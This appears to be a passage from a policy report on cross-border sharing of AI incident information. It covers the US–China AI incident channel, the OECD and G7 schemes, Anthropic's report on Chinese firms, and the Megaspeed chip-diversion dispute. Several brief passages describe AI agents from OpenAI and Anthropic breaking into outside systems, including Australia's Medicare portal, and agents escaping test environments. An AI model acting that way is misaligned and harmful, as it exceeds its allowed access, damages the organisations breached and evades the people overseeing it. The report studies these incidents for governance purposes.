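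Any new duty would also need people able to enforce it. The government wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models independently, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked how it would find staff with the necessary skills. The parliamentary committee proposed that developers give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. This would make more evidence available, but it would have covered the Medicare agent only if OpenAI had trained the agent's model in Australia.

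Earlier detection by Services Australia might have saved more time than any of these rules. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and the portal was an ageing system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion. Information Age reported that Gallagher has asked for the data to move to the government's newer, better-protected site. If staff had noticed the test file on 19 June, they would have known about an intruder twelve weeks earlier, though perhaps not that it was an OpenAI agent.

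## The US–China incident channel and other agreements to share incident information

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington that their governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents, in the same week that Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach. Australia had depended on a late email from OpenAI for its warning, whereas under this agreement a government would send it. By mid-November neither side had publicly explained what counts as an incident, who would send the warning or what it would contain.

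### What Washington and Beijing published in September

Trade negotiators made the agreement. According to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two countries' trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They set up an AI dialogue under He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and held its first session during the talks. Trump and Xi met on 24 September, and both governments then published short summaries.

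| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next session | By November 2026 | Before the end of November |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expects an exchange of good practice | Not in the public summary |

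The American wording comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two governments use different terms for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a White House announcement that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reported the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it respected the American wording and that the two sides could discuss it further. Chinese texts still refer to AI. The difference may be only a matter of style, since Trump wants all US documents to use the new term. But if American officials took the term literally, an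 accident with an ordinary chatbot or agent might count as an incident in Beijing and not in Washington.

A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a narrow warning channel was closer to American thinking than to China's usual preference for broad, multilateral rules. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not deny the comparison and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI but that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

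### The November meetings

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

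Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included this in a written statement. The Chinese accounts of the meeting mention human control of AI only in general terms, so the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's own statement. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed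 a narrower principle, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The AI dialogue was a separate meeting. In September Bessent expected senior officials to hold it in Shenzhen about two months later, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing the agenda and list of participants. On 10 November Bessent said the Americans hoped to discuss topics including a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public reports do not make clear whether the session took place.

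### What a warning has to contain

If an American company's test agent broke into a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the ministry's security staff would see an intrusion from American servers and could not easily tell it from a US intelligence operation. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments that already distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation.

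A message from Washington could prevent that mistake if it named the company, the time of the breach and the internet addresses the agent had used, because the Chinese staff could check those details against their own logs. An assurance without these details that the intrusion was an accident would be much less convincing, since a government caught spying could say the same thing.

Chinese officials seem to have thought about this. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiating team on what the two sides still had to settle. World Journal lists their points:

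- which risks count as major, and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report;
- how quickly it must report them;
- what information it must share.

The account argued that further coordination is impossible if the two sides cannot agree on what a major risk is.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident addresses most of these questions. It was adopted months after the Chernobyl disaster, and both China and the United States are parties. It requires a state to warn others when radioactive material from one of its facilities may cross a border.

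| Question | Nuclear accident convention | US–China AI channel, as made public by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | An actual or likely release that may cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety | A "serious incident", undefined |
| Who calls whom? | Contact points that each state names in advance and keeps available at all times, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency | No named contact |
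| How fast? | "Forthwith" | Promptly, with no deadline |
| What does the message contain? | Time, exact place, the facility, the known or assumed cause, the likely course of the release, protective measures | Nothing specified |
| May the receiver publish it? | Yes, unless the sender gave it in confidence | Nothing specified |

The convention is vague in places too. It sets no deadline in hours for reporting, and the state where the accident happened judges whether the release matters to other states. It also lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The AI channel has a more serious version of the same problem, because neither government has explained whether it covers systems run by its military or intelligence agencies, and a rival would most want explanations of incidents involving those systems.

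The bigger difference is that a state that hides a large radiation release can expect its neighbours to find out. A Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl two days after the accident, before Moscow had announced anything. AI agents often leave no such trace. Services Australia did not notice its intruder, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about break-ins by its models. A government could therefore stay silent at little risk, which makes the exact terms of an AI agreement more important than those of a nuclear one.

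### Who would make the call

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or how the other side should respond to an alert. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent know each other from tariff negotiations, which may help with access to the two countries' leaders. However, neither the US Treasury nor a Chinese vice-premier's trade team would normally be the first to learn of a runaway agent.

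The previous attempt suffered because the two sides sent different kinds of officials. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator took part only in support. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The new channel depends on two individuals, so a change of Treasury secretary could end it too unless the governments also name permanent offices.

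A channel can also fail because one side stops answering. China suspended military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore them in November 2023 but have made little use of them since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new working group on military crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. An AI channel under the trade negotiators would be vulnerable to suspension too, because China has often responded to American measures by cancelling talks.

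How quickly the two governments can share information also depends on companies. The US government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and nothing in the public terms requires a company to inform its own government. There is no sign that OpenAI informed the US government after the Medicare breach. Since late 2025, China's internet regulator has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, though the rule covers attacks on their own networks more clearly than harm their models do elsewhere. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint. This matters for the channel because weak regulation could leave the US government unaware of incidents.

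### What the OECD, G7 and testing institutes share

People often use "sharing incident information" to describe very different arrangements. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a US government workshop, distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge in all directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority within a set period. Incident response is joint work to contain damage as it happens. The EU's reporting duty is a form of incident reporting. A US–China warning would resemble an incident report, but a government would send it, and it might also have to start a response.

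Most international schemes fall into the first group.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What they exchange | Confidential or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Any government or organisation that adopts it | A common way of describing incidents | Public, in the OECD's own use |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Answers about how they manage risks | Public |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Test methods and joint results | Mostly public |
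| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Confidential among members |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Warnings of serious incidents | Probably confidential |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as what happened, when, how severe it was and what kind of system was involved. Anyone who uses the framework must fill in seven of them. Two regulators that adopt it can compare their records without first reconciling their categories. Countries don't have to adopt the framework, and it includes no system for sending reports.

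The OECD also runs a public monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles. It could not have warned Australia of the Medicare breach, which was not in the news until the prime minister announced it. The OECD's definitions could still help a channel like the US–China one. They separate an *incident*, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a *hazard*, which could plausibly lead to harm. Both matter because a government that reported only harm could have left out the Medicare breach, since nobody has found that the agent saw a patient's records.

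The G7 framework also dates from February 2025, and the OECD runs it. Companies fill in a questionnaire on how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, including how they handle incidents. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had their answers published that April. The answers let outsiders compare the companies' procedures, but they are self-reported, and a company can describe a good procedure without disclosing any incidents.

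The AI testing institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU formed a network in November 2024, and dropped the word "safety" from its name late in 2025. Members have run the same tests on the same models in several languages and compared the results. In 2025 they tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

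Some members also see confidential material, but they get it through their own agreements with companies. The British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024 and published some of their findings. The network has no duty to pass on incident reports. Australia is a member, yet its AI Safety Institute heard of the Medicare breach days after another Australian agency did. China does not belong to the network.

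The most confidential exchange takes place between companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers, runs a channel for sharing information about flaws such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to NIST's slides, the forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The slides also caution governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, since companies would probably share less if what they shared could be used as evidence against them.

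### Anthropic's report and the inquiry in China

In September 2026, a Chinese regulator received evidence from an American company without either government arranging it. Anthropic published a report alleging that seven Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, SenseTime, MiniMax and Xiaomi) had used Claude illicitly on a large scale. The most serious allegation was that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude, so that customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their data to an American company.

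Asianet Newsable reported, citing Anthropic's records, that Moonshot routed more than 23 million exchanges to Claude between May and July, and DeepSeek more than 12.1 million in 14 days in July. Some of the exchanges came from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force, and included data for comparing a person's movements with police records and identity numbers. Others concerned footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them near facilities linked to the Chinese military.

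The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, then summoned all seven companies and narrowed its inquiry to DeepSeek and Moonshot. It was reportedly examining whether sensitive police, military and corporate data had gone to American models. This account comes from The Information, a technology news site, and Asianet Newsable repeated it on 22 September, two days before the Trump–Xi summit. The CAC is not known to have published any findings.

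Anthropic had the requests that arrived at its servers, while the two Chinese companies had the records of which customers had sent them and what those customers had agreed to. The CAC can compel the Chinese companies to answer, but not Anthropic. Mutual legal assistance was probably also unavailable, because the CAC's inquiry is not known to be a criminal case. Publication gave the CAC specific dates, volumes and examples to put to the companies.

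Anthropic had its own reasons to publish. It competes with these companies, accuses them of extracting Claude's abilities to build their own models, and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The CAC was instead concerned about the loss of Chinese data. A report written to protect an American company's product happened to expose a possible breach of Chinese rules, but regulators cannot count on such overlaps. Anthropic also chose what to publish, and the CAC could question the Chinese companies about what was left out only if it knew what to ask.

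### Chinese and American limits on handing evidence over

The Chinese laws that make the alleged transfers a problem also restrict Chinese companies from helping foreign investigators. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, an organisation in China may not give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about US$700,000) and ordered to suspend business. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data, and a 2018 law requires approval for help with foreign criminal cases. State secrets law would probably also restrict the sharing of much of the police and military material in Anthropic's examples.

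These rules are less absolute in practice than on paper. The Data Security Law does not define which foreign bodies count as law enforcement, and DeepSeek answered questions from South Korea's privacy regulator in 2025. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese firm without their consent, and DeepSeek stopped doing so. DeepSeek wanted to return to South Korean app stores after the regulator had persuaded it to withdraw its app. A company without that incentive could cite the law to justify sending nothing.

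The Chinese government can still share information itself under the approval requirement. Because the requirement gives Beijing control over what Chinese companies tell foreign authorities, a working incident channel could become the normal way for that information to leave China. But American officials would receive only the government's version and could not lawfully obtain the companies' records in China to check it.

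American officials also face limits on what they can share. They can give classified information to a foreign government only after deciding that the disclosure serves US interests, and much of what US agencies know about cyberattacks is classified because disclosing it would reveal how they learned it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information unless another law allows it. Such information would often include details of an unreleased model, its test environment or the flaw it used to escape. The SAFE WEB Act makes an exception for some FTC files, but the FTC would have good reason to doubt a Chinese agency's promise of confidentiality, because China's security services can demand that agency's files.

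Telling a rival about an unrepaired security flaw is also risky, because the rival could use the flaw before the owner fixes it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. For a breach like the one in Australia, a first message could give the time, the addresses the agent used and the systems it touched, and leave out how the model worked. OpenAI sent Services Australia roughly that much in its email, so the law should not be a serious obstacle if the company agrees. Naming the company would help the receiving government believe the message, but an American developer that expected Washington to identify it to Beijing might hesitate to report the incident.

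## Megaspeed and the dispute between Singapore, Malaysia and the United States

Singapore's police spent a year investigating whether Megaspeed, a local cloud company, had lied about where its AI servers were going, then decided they could not prove a case against its former chief executive. American agencies were also investigating the company. In November 2026 Singapore complained publicly that the American agencies had given it little help, while Malaysian ministers gave several accounts of their country's part. The three governments are on good terms and their police forces deal with each other routinely, whereas Washington and Beijing had been trying to build a channel between rivals.

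Megaspeed International buys servers with Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power from data centres elsewhere in South-East Asia. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) described it as the kind of fast-growing start-up that Singapore has been keen to attract. It grew out of a Chinese game developer, 7Road, and became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*.

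Megaspeed faces two suspicions. The first is that it rented chips over the internet to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which US rules largely allowed until November 2026. The second is diversion, meaning that some of the chips themselves went to China without a US licence. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) treats the renting as established and the diversion as a suspicion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government is known to have charged it.

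### Two investigations of one company

The dates below come from official statements by the two governments.

| Date | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Police and customs open an investigation | |
| May 2025 | | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| 24 June 2025 | Police interview Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, and take her passport | BIS carries out a post-shipment verification |
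| 7 July 2025 | Police and prosecutors ask for help with the server maker Supermicro | |
| From September 2025 | Police repeat the request to the Justice Department and the FBI | The Justice Department has taken over the case at some point since June |
| February 2026 | Police find insufficient evidence against Alice Huang | |
| 12 November 2026 | The government publishes its account and its complaint | |
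| 16 November 2026 | | Commerce and Justice publish their account |
| 23 November 2026 | | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Commerce acted after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. Mint cites a *New York Times* report that an American official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Unopened boxes could mean that the owner planned to ship the equipment elsewhere, but a data centre still being fitted out would also have them.

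Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that no foreign government had asked for its investigation and that Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from the June check. For about four months, therefore, both governments were investigating the company without Singapore knowing about the American investigation. The Americans could have known that Singapore was looking into server sales, because a minister had discussed the sales at a press conference in March 2025.

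The two governments also describe the June check differently. The American departments wrote that BIS agents carried it out "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials" and interviewed Alice Huang. In Singapore's account, BIS carried out a voluntary check with Huang present, and Singapore's police interviewed her the same day for their own case. Both accounts could be accurate if Singaporean officers accompanied the BIS agents. But each government had a reason for its wording. Describing a joint check helps Washington answer a complaint about a lack of cooperation, while describing separate interviews supports Singapore's position that it was enforcing its own law and not America's.

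The visit probably helped Singapore more than either statement suggests. Alice Huang, one of the company's controllers, was a Hong Kong resident, and none of the six other people under investigation has been in Singapore since the case began in February 2025. The American check brought Huang to Singapore, where the police could question her and stop her from leaving.

### Why Singapore needed foreign records

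Singapore's case was about false declarations, because breaking US export rules is not in itself an offence there. The police suspected that servers exported to Malaysia had gone on to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared.

To prove this, they had to show where the servers really went. To convict an individual, they would also have to show that the person knew the declaration was false when it was made. If a company meant to install servers in Malaysia but resold them a year later, its original declaration was true. The most useful evidence would therefore be the order papers and emails from the time of purchase, and records of each server's later movements.

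| What the police had to establish | Who probably held the records | Who could compel them |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer told the supplier about the destination | The buyer in Singapore, and Supermicro | Singapore for the buyer's copies, the United States for Supermicro's |
| Which servers, by serial number, each order covered | Supermicro | The United States |
| Whether the servers reached Malaysia and stayed there | Malaysian customs and data centres | Malaysia |
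| Where they went if they left | Customs, carriers and buyers in the next country | That country |

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, a position Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated in Canberra on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Enforcing American controls directly would have made Singapore's task easier, because prosecutors could concentrate on whether restricted goods had moved without a permit and would have less need to prove what somebody believed when signing a form.

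Neither Wong nor the ministry spelled out the reasons for the policy, but Singapore's dependence on trade with both the United States and China is probably one of them. China has export controls of its own, and if Singapore's customs officers enforced one country's list, the other could demand the same. Singapore does control strategic goods under its own law, but that law largely follows lists that many countries have agreed on, while the US chip rules are not based on such an agreement.

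### The requests about Supermicro

Supermicro has an office in Singapore, and the police could presumably demand any records held there. But in its complaint, the ministry described Singapore as depending on the company's cooperation and then on American help in securing it, which suggests that the important records were elsewhere.

The police and the Attorney-General's Chambers first asked for that help at a meeting with US authorities on 7 July 2025, two weeks after the BIS check. The police repeated the request several times from September. By November 2026, according to the ministry, Singapore had still received "limited information or assistance in respect of the company".

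The ministry has not said whether any of these requests was a formal one for mutual legal assistance. The two countries have no general treaty on such assistance, only an older agreement on drug cases, but US law lets a federal judge order a company to produce evidence for a foreign criminal investigation even without a treaty. A request made at a meeting or in a letter between police forces does not start that process. The complaint is more serious if Singapore made a formal request, because informal requests would have set no procedure or deadline for the Americans.

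Dual unlawfulness should not have been the obstacle, because lying to an American supplier about where controlled servers will end up is also an offence in the United States, and American prosecutors bring such cases.

A more likely explanation is that the Americans were pursuing their own case. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others over servers allegedly sent to China. Prosecutors preparing such arrests would not want foreign police questioning the company about the same trade. American grand juries also gather evidence in secret, and a court can release it for a foreign criminal investigation only if the US government asks. This would explain the silence before March, but not the silence in the eight months after.

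In February 2026, after consulting prosecutors, Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They issued a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and returned her passport on 26 February after holding it for eight months. She left Singapore the same day, and the country has barred her from returning.

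It is unclear whether Supermicro's records would have changed the result. The ministry did not claim they would have, and a supplier's files might show a false declaration without showing who was behind it. The investigation of Megaspeed and the six others continues, but the police can no longer reach any of these people, and the only one they had held is barred from returning.

### What the Americans said in reply

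The dispute became public because of a scandal at Nvidia. In early November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang of spying for China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with her. He resigned on 12 November, the day Singapore published its account. The spying allegation remains unproven. Beijing denies it, Singapore never investigated it, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

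No American agency has answered Singapore's complaint directly. When a reporter asked three of them about it, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department referred the reporter to its March announcement about the arrests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The Justice Department may have been hinting that it considered its own prosecution to be its contribution, but its reply did not explain the unanswered requests.

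The US Commerce and Justice Departments wrote their joint statement of 16 November mainly to rebut reports about how they had handled the case at home, and it does not mention Supermicro or Singapore's requests. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, compares the two accounts. American newspapers had reported that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted its investigators in August 2025. The departments described the case's transfer to the Justice Department as the normal next step after the June check.

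Both versions place the transfer in the second half of 2025. Singapore raised Supermicro with "the US authorities" in July and was addressing the Justice Department and the FBI by September, so its request may have been transferred along with the case.

According to a November headline on Head Topics, Indonesian police found empty server racks in an "FBI-linked raid" on a Megaspeed subsidiary. If the headline is accurate, Indonesia may have been helping the FBI while Singapore was still waiting for the FBI's help with the same case.

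### Malaysia's changing accounts

Malaysia was the transit country, and its customs records could show whether the servers had stayed there. Over five days, its ministers gave four accounts of what they knew. The first three come from The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* and the last from its *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Speedmatrix is Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

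| Date in November 2026 | Who | Account | What it implies about requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Johari Abdul Ghani, trade minister | Speedmatrix is not under investigation, because there is no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" | Malaysia waits for evidence or for another government to ask |
| 13 | Trade ministry | It has never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and it is checking with customs whether any chips left Malaysia lawfully | Malaysia can begin checks without a request |
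| 13 | Anwar Ibrahim, prime minister | Nothing indicates that Megaspeed moved chips out of Malaysia, and neither Singapore nor the United States has made a formal request | Any earlier contact was informal or did not reach the prime minister |
| 14 | Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, home minister | Police have been investigating alleged chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, following US allegations | American suspicions reached the police without a formal request |

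The trade ministry's statement was partly a correction. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, and the ministry explained that such visits were routine monitoring and did not clear any company. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) noted that the ministry never said what it had not cleared the two companies of.

The first and last accounts are the hardest to reconcile. Saifuddin said the trade ministry was the lead agency for the police inquiry, which falls under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, and that the police had kept the ministry informed. Johari, who runs that ministry, had said four days earlier that Speedmatrix was not under investigation. Both statements can be true if the police were investigating the chip trade in general and not Speedmatrix specifically. Even so, the ministry had received police reports on chip diversion for a year and a half and should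 have known that the company's name might come up.

Singapore's ministry wrote that it had sought information from the United States "and other destination jurisdictions", which it did not name. Malaysia is the obvious candidate, yet Anwar knew of no formal request. Both accounts could be true if Singapore's police called their Malaysian colleagues directly, as neighbouring forces often do. Singapore may also have sent a formal request to Malaysia's attorney general, who handles mutual legal assistance, and the prime minister may not have been told. Or Singapore may have meant only the places where it thought the servers had finally gone.

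Singapore could formally request evidence from Malaysia under a South-East Asian treaty on mutual legal assistance, an option it did not have with the United States. If Singapore did not use the treaty, its police were looking separately for the same kind of evidence on chip diversion that Malaysian police had been gathering since April 2025. Saifuddin said the trade ministry would pass the findings to "the relevant parties", but did not name them.

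Even a formal request might have produced little. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and it began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country only in July 2025, five months after Singapore opened its case. Data centres do not have to tell the government who uses their computers. For earlier shipments, investigators would probably have had only ordinary customs declarations, which a smuggler would have falsified.

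According to the Lowyat.NET article *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*, Johari later argued that Malaysia could not enforce its rules effectively unless Nvidia was open about who was buying its chips. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners in Malaysia to identify their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, so it holds some of the information that Malaysia does not collect under its own law.

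### The estimate of 240,000 chips

The Information reported that at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $7.5 billion, reached China through companies linked to Alice Huang. This is the most widely repeated figure in the affair, but no government has confirmed it. According to Mint's summary, about $4.6 billion of the chips were imported through Megaspeed between 2023 and 2025, another $2 billion went through Speedmatrix, and the rest came through Shanghai Century Litong, a company linked to Huang's sister.

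There is good reason to doubt it. Grunewald gives the same $4.6 billion as the value of servers that Megaspeed bought to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Servers rented out from Malaysia have not gone to China, even if their users are there. If most of Megaspeed's purchases are still in South-East Asian data centres, the number of chips physically diverted is far below 240,000.

Reuters obtained 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia equipment, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026). Some of the largest contracts were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The documents do not identify the end users or show that any hardware reached China.

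A loan filing provided better evidence of physical diversion. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a Chinese bank, and the filing gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Nobody has shown how it got there, and Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had first bought it.

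Police in Singapore, Malaysia or the United States would have to go through Taiwan to ask Gigabyte that question, which would add a fourth government to the case. The discovery proves that restricted hardware reached one site in China, but one rack and one other server there are too little evidence for an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

### The Entity List action of 23 November

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List seventeen months after its officials had visited the company. It also listed Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Indonesian and Thai subsidiaries, Apex, and two other firms, Swiftdata and MSFusion. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

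That test is much easier to meet than the one Singapore's police faced. BIS only has to show a risk of future diversion, not where any server went or what anyone intended, so it did not need evidence from Singapore or Malaysia. The companies had no trial, and Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

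BIS could have acted sooner. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the listing for months but that Commerce "has the pen". RedState is a partisan outlet, but the remark is Bessent's own. The Commerce Department has not explained the delay. After two weeks of intense press coverage, it acted on the day Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia as chief executive.

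In the meantime, the only restriction that named Megaspeed was Nvidia's own "no sell" list, to which Nvidia had added the company in June 2025. Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Such chips usually reach customers inside servers that other companies build and sell, so Nvidia's list may not have stopped every supplier. By contrast, anyone who knowingly breaches the Entity List commits an offence.

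Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls, noticed that BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so McGuire argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to get them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argued that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. In that case, the listing means that BIS will now normally refuse licence applications. This seems the better reading for the chips at the centre of the case, though Megaspeed could still get less powerful foreign-made ones.

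In response to the US listing, Megaspeed's chairman, James Tan Yong Pong, said the company had hired a US law firm to review its chip stock and compliance, according to Lowyat.NET's *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. The review could produce the first full inventory of Megaspeed's chips, but the company will decide who sees it. MSFusion, which was also listed, denied any ownership link with Megaspeed. Company filings show that Megaspeed named MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024 and that MSFusion's sole shareholder by 2026 was a Cayman Islands company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

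Malaysia responded faster than it had to any earlier request. On 24 November the trade ministry announced that it would advise every data centre operator not to host or serve the seven companies. Three days later the Cabinet heard a directive that Malaysian firms should not do business with them, according to Lowyat.NET's *Malaysian Firms Told To Avoid US-Blacklisted Companies Over NVIDIA Chip Issue*. Malaysia is not legally required to apply the American list, but its companies depend on American chips. A week earlier, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had also threatened penalties, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), against countries that "tolerate evasion" of its new licence rule.

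The ministry also corrected the US list. It could trace only two of the three companies listed under Malaysia, because the third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian company that does not operate in Malaysian data centres. BIS may have had a Malaysian address for the company. If not, the error suggests that US officials had not checked the list with the ministry beforehand.

Shutting these companies out may make the investigation harder. If data centres evict Speedmatrix, its servers will have to be moved or sold while Malaysian customs officers are trying to find out which are still in the country. Counting the servers on site before any eviction would avoid this problem, but the ministry has not announced a count.

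### The mechanism Singapore and Washington are building

In Canberra, Wong described a new arrangement under which Singapore and the United States were working to share information and "to work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He was milder about America's past help than his home affairs ministry had been twelve days earlier. Asked whether the Americans had done enough, he replied, "We did ask for some information – not all of it was forthcoming."

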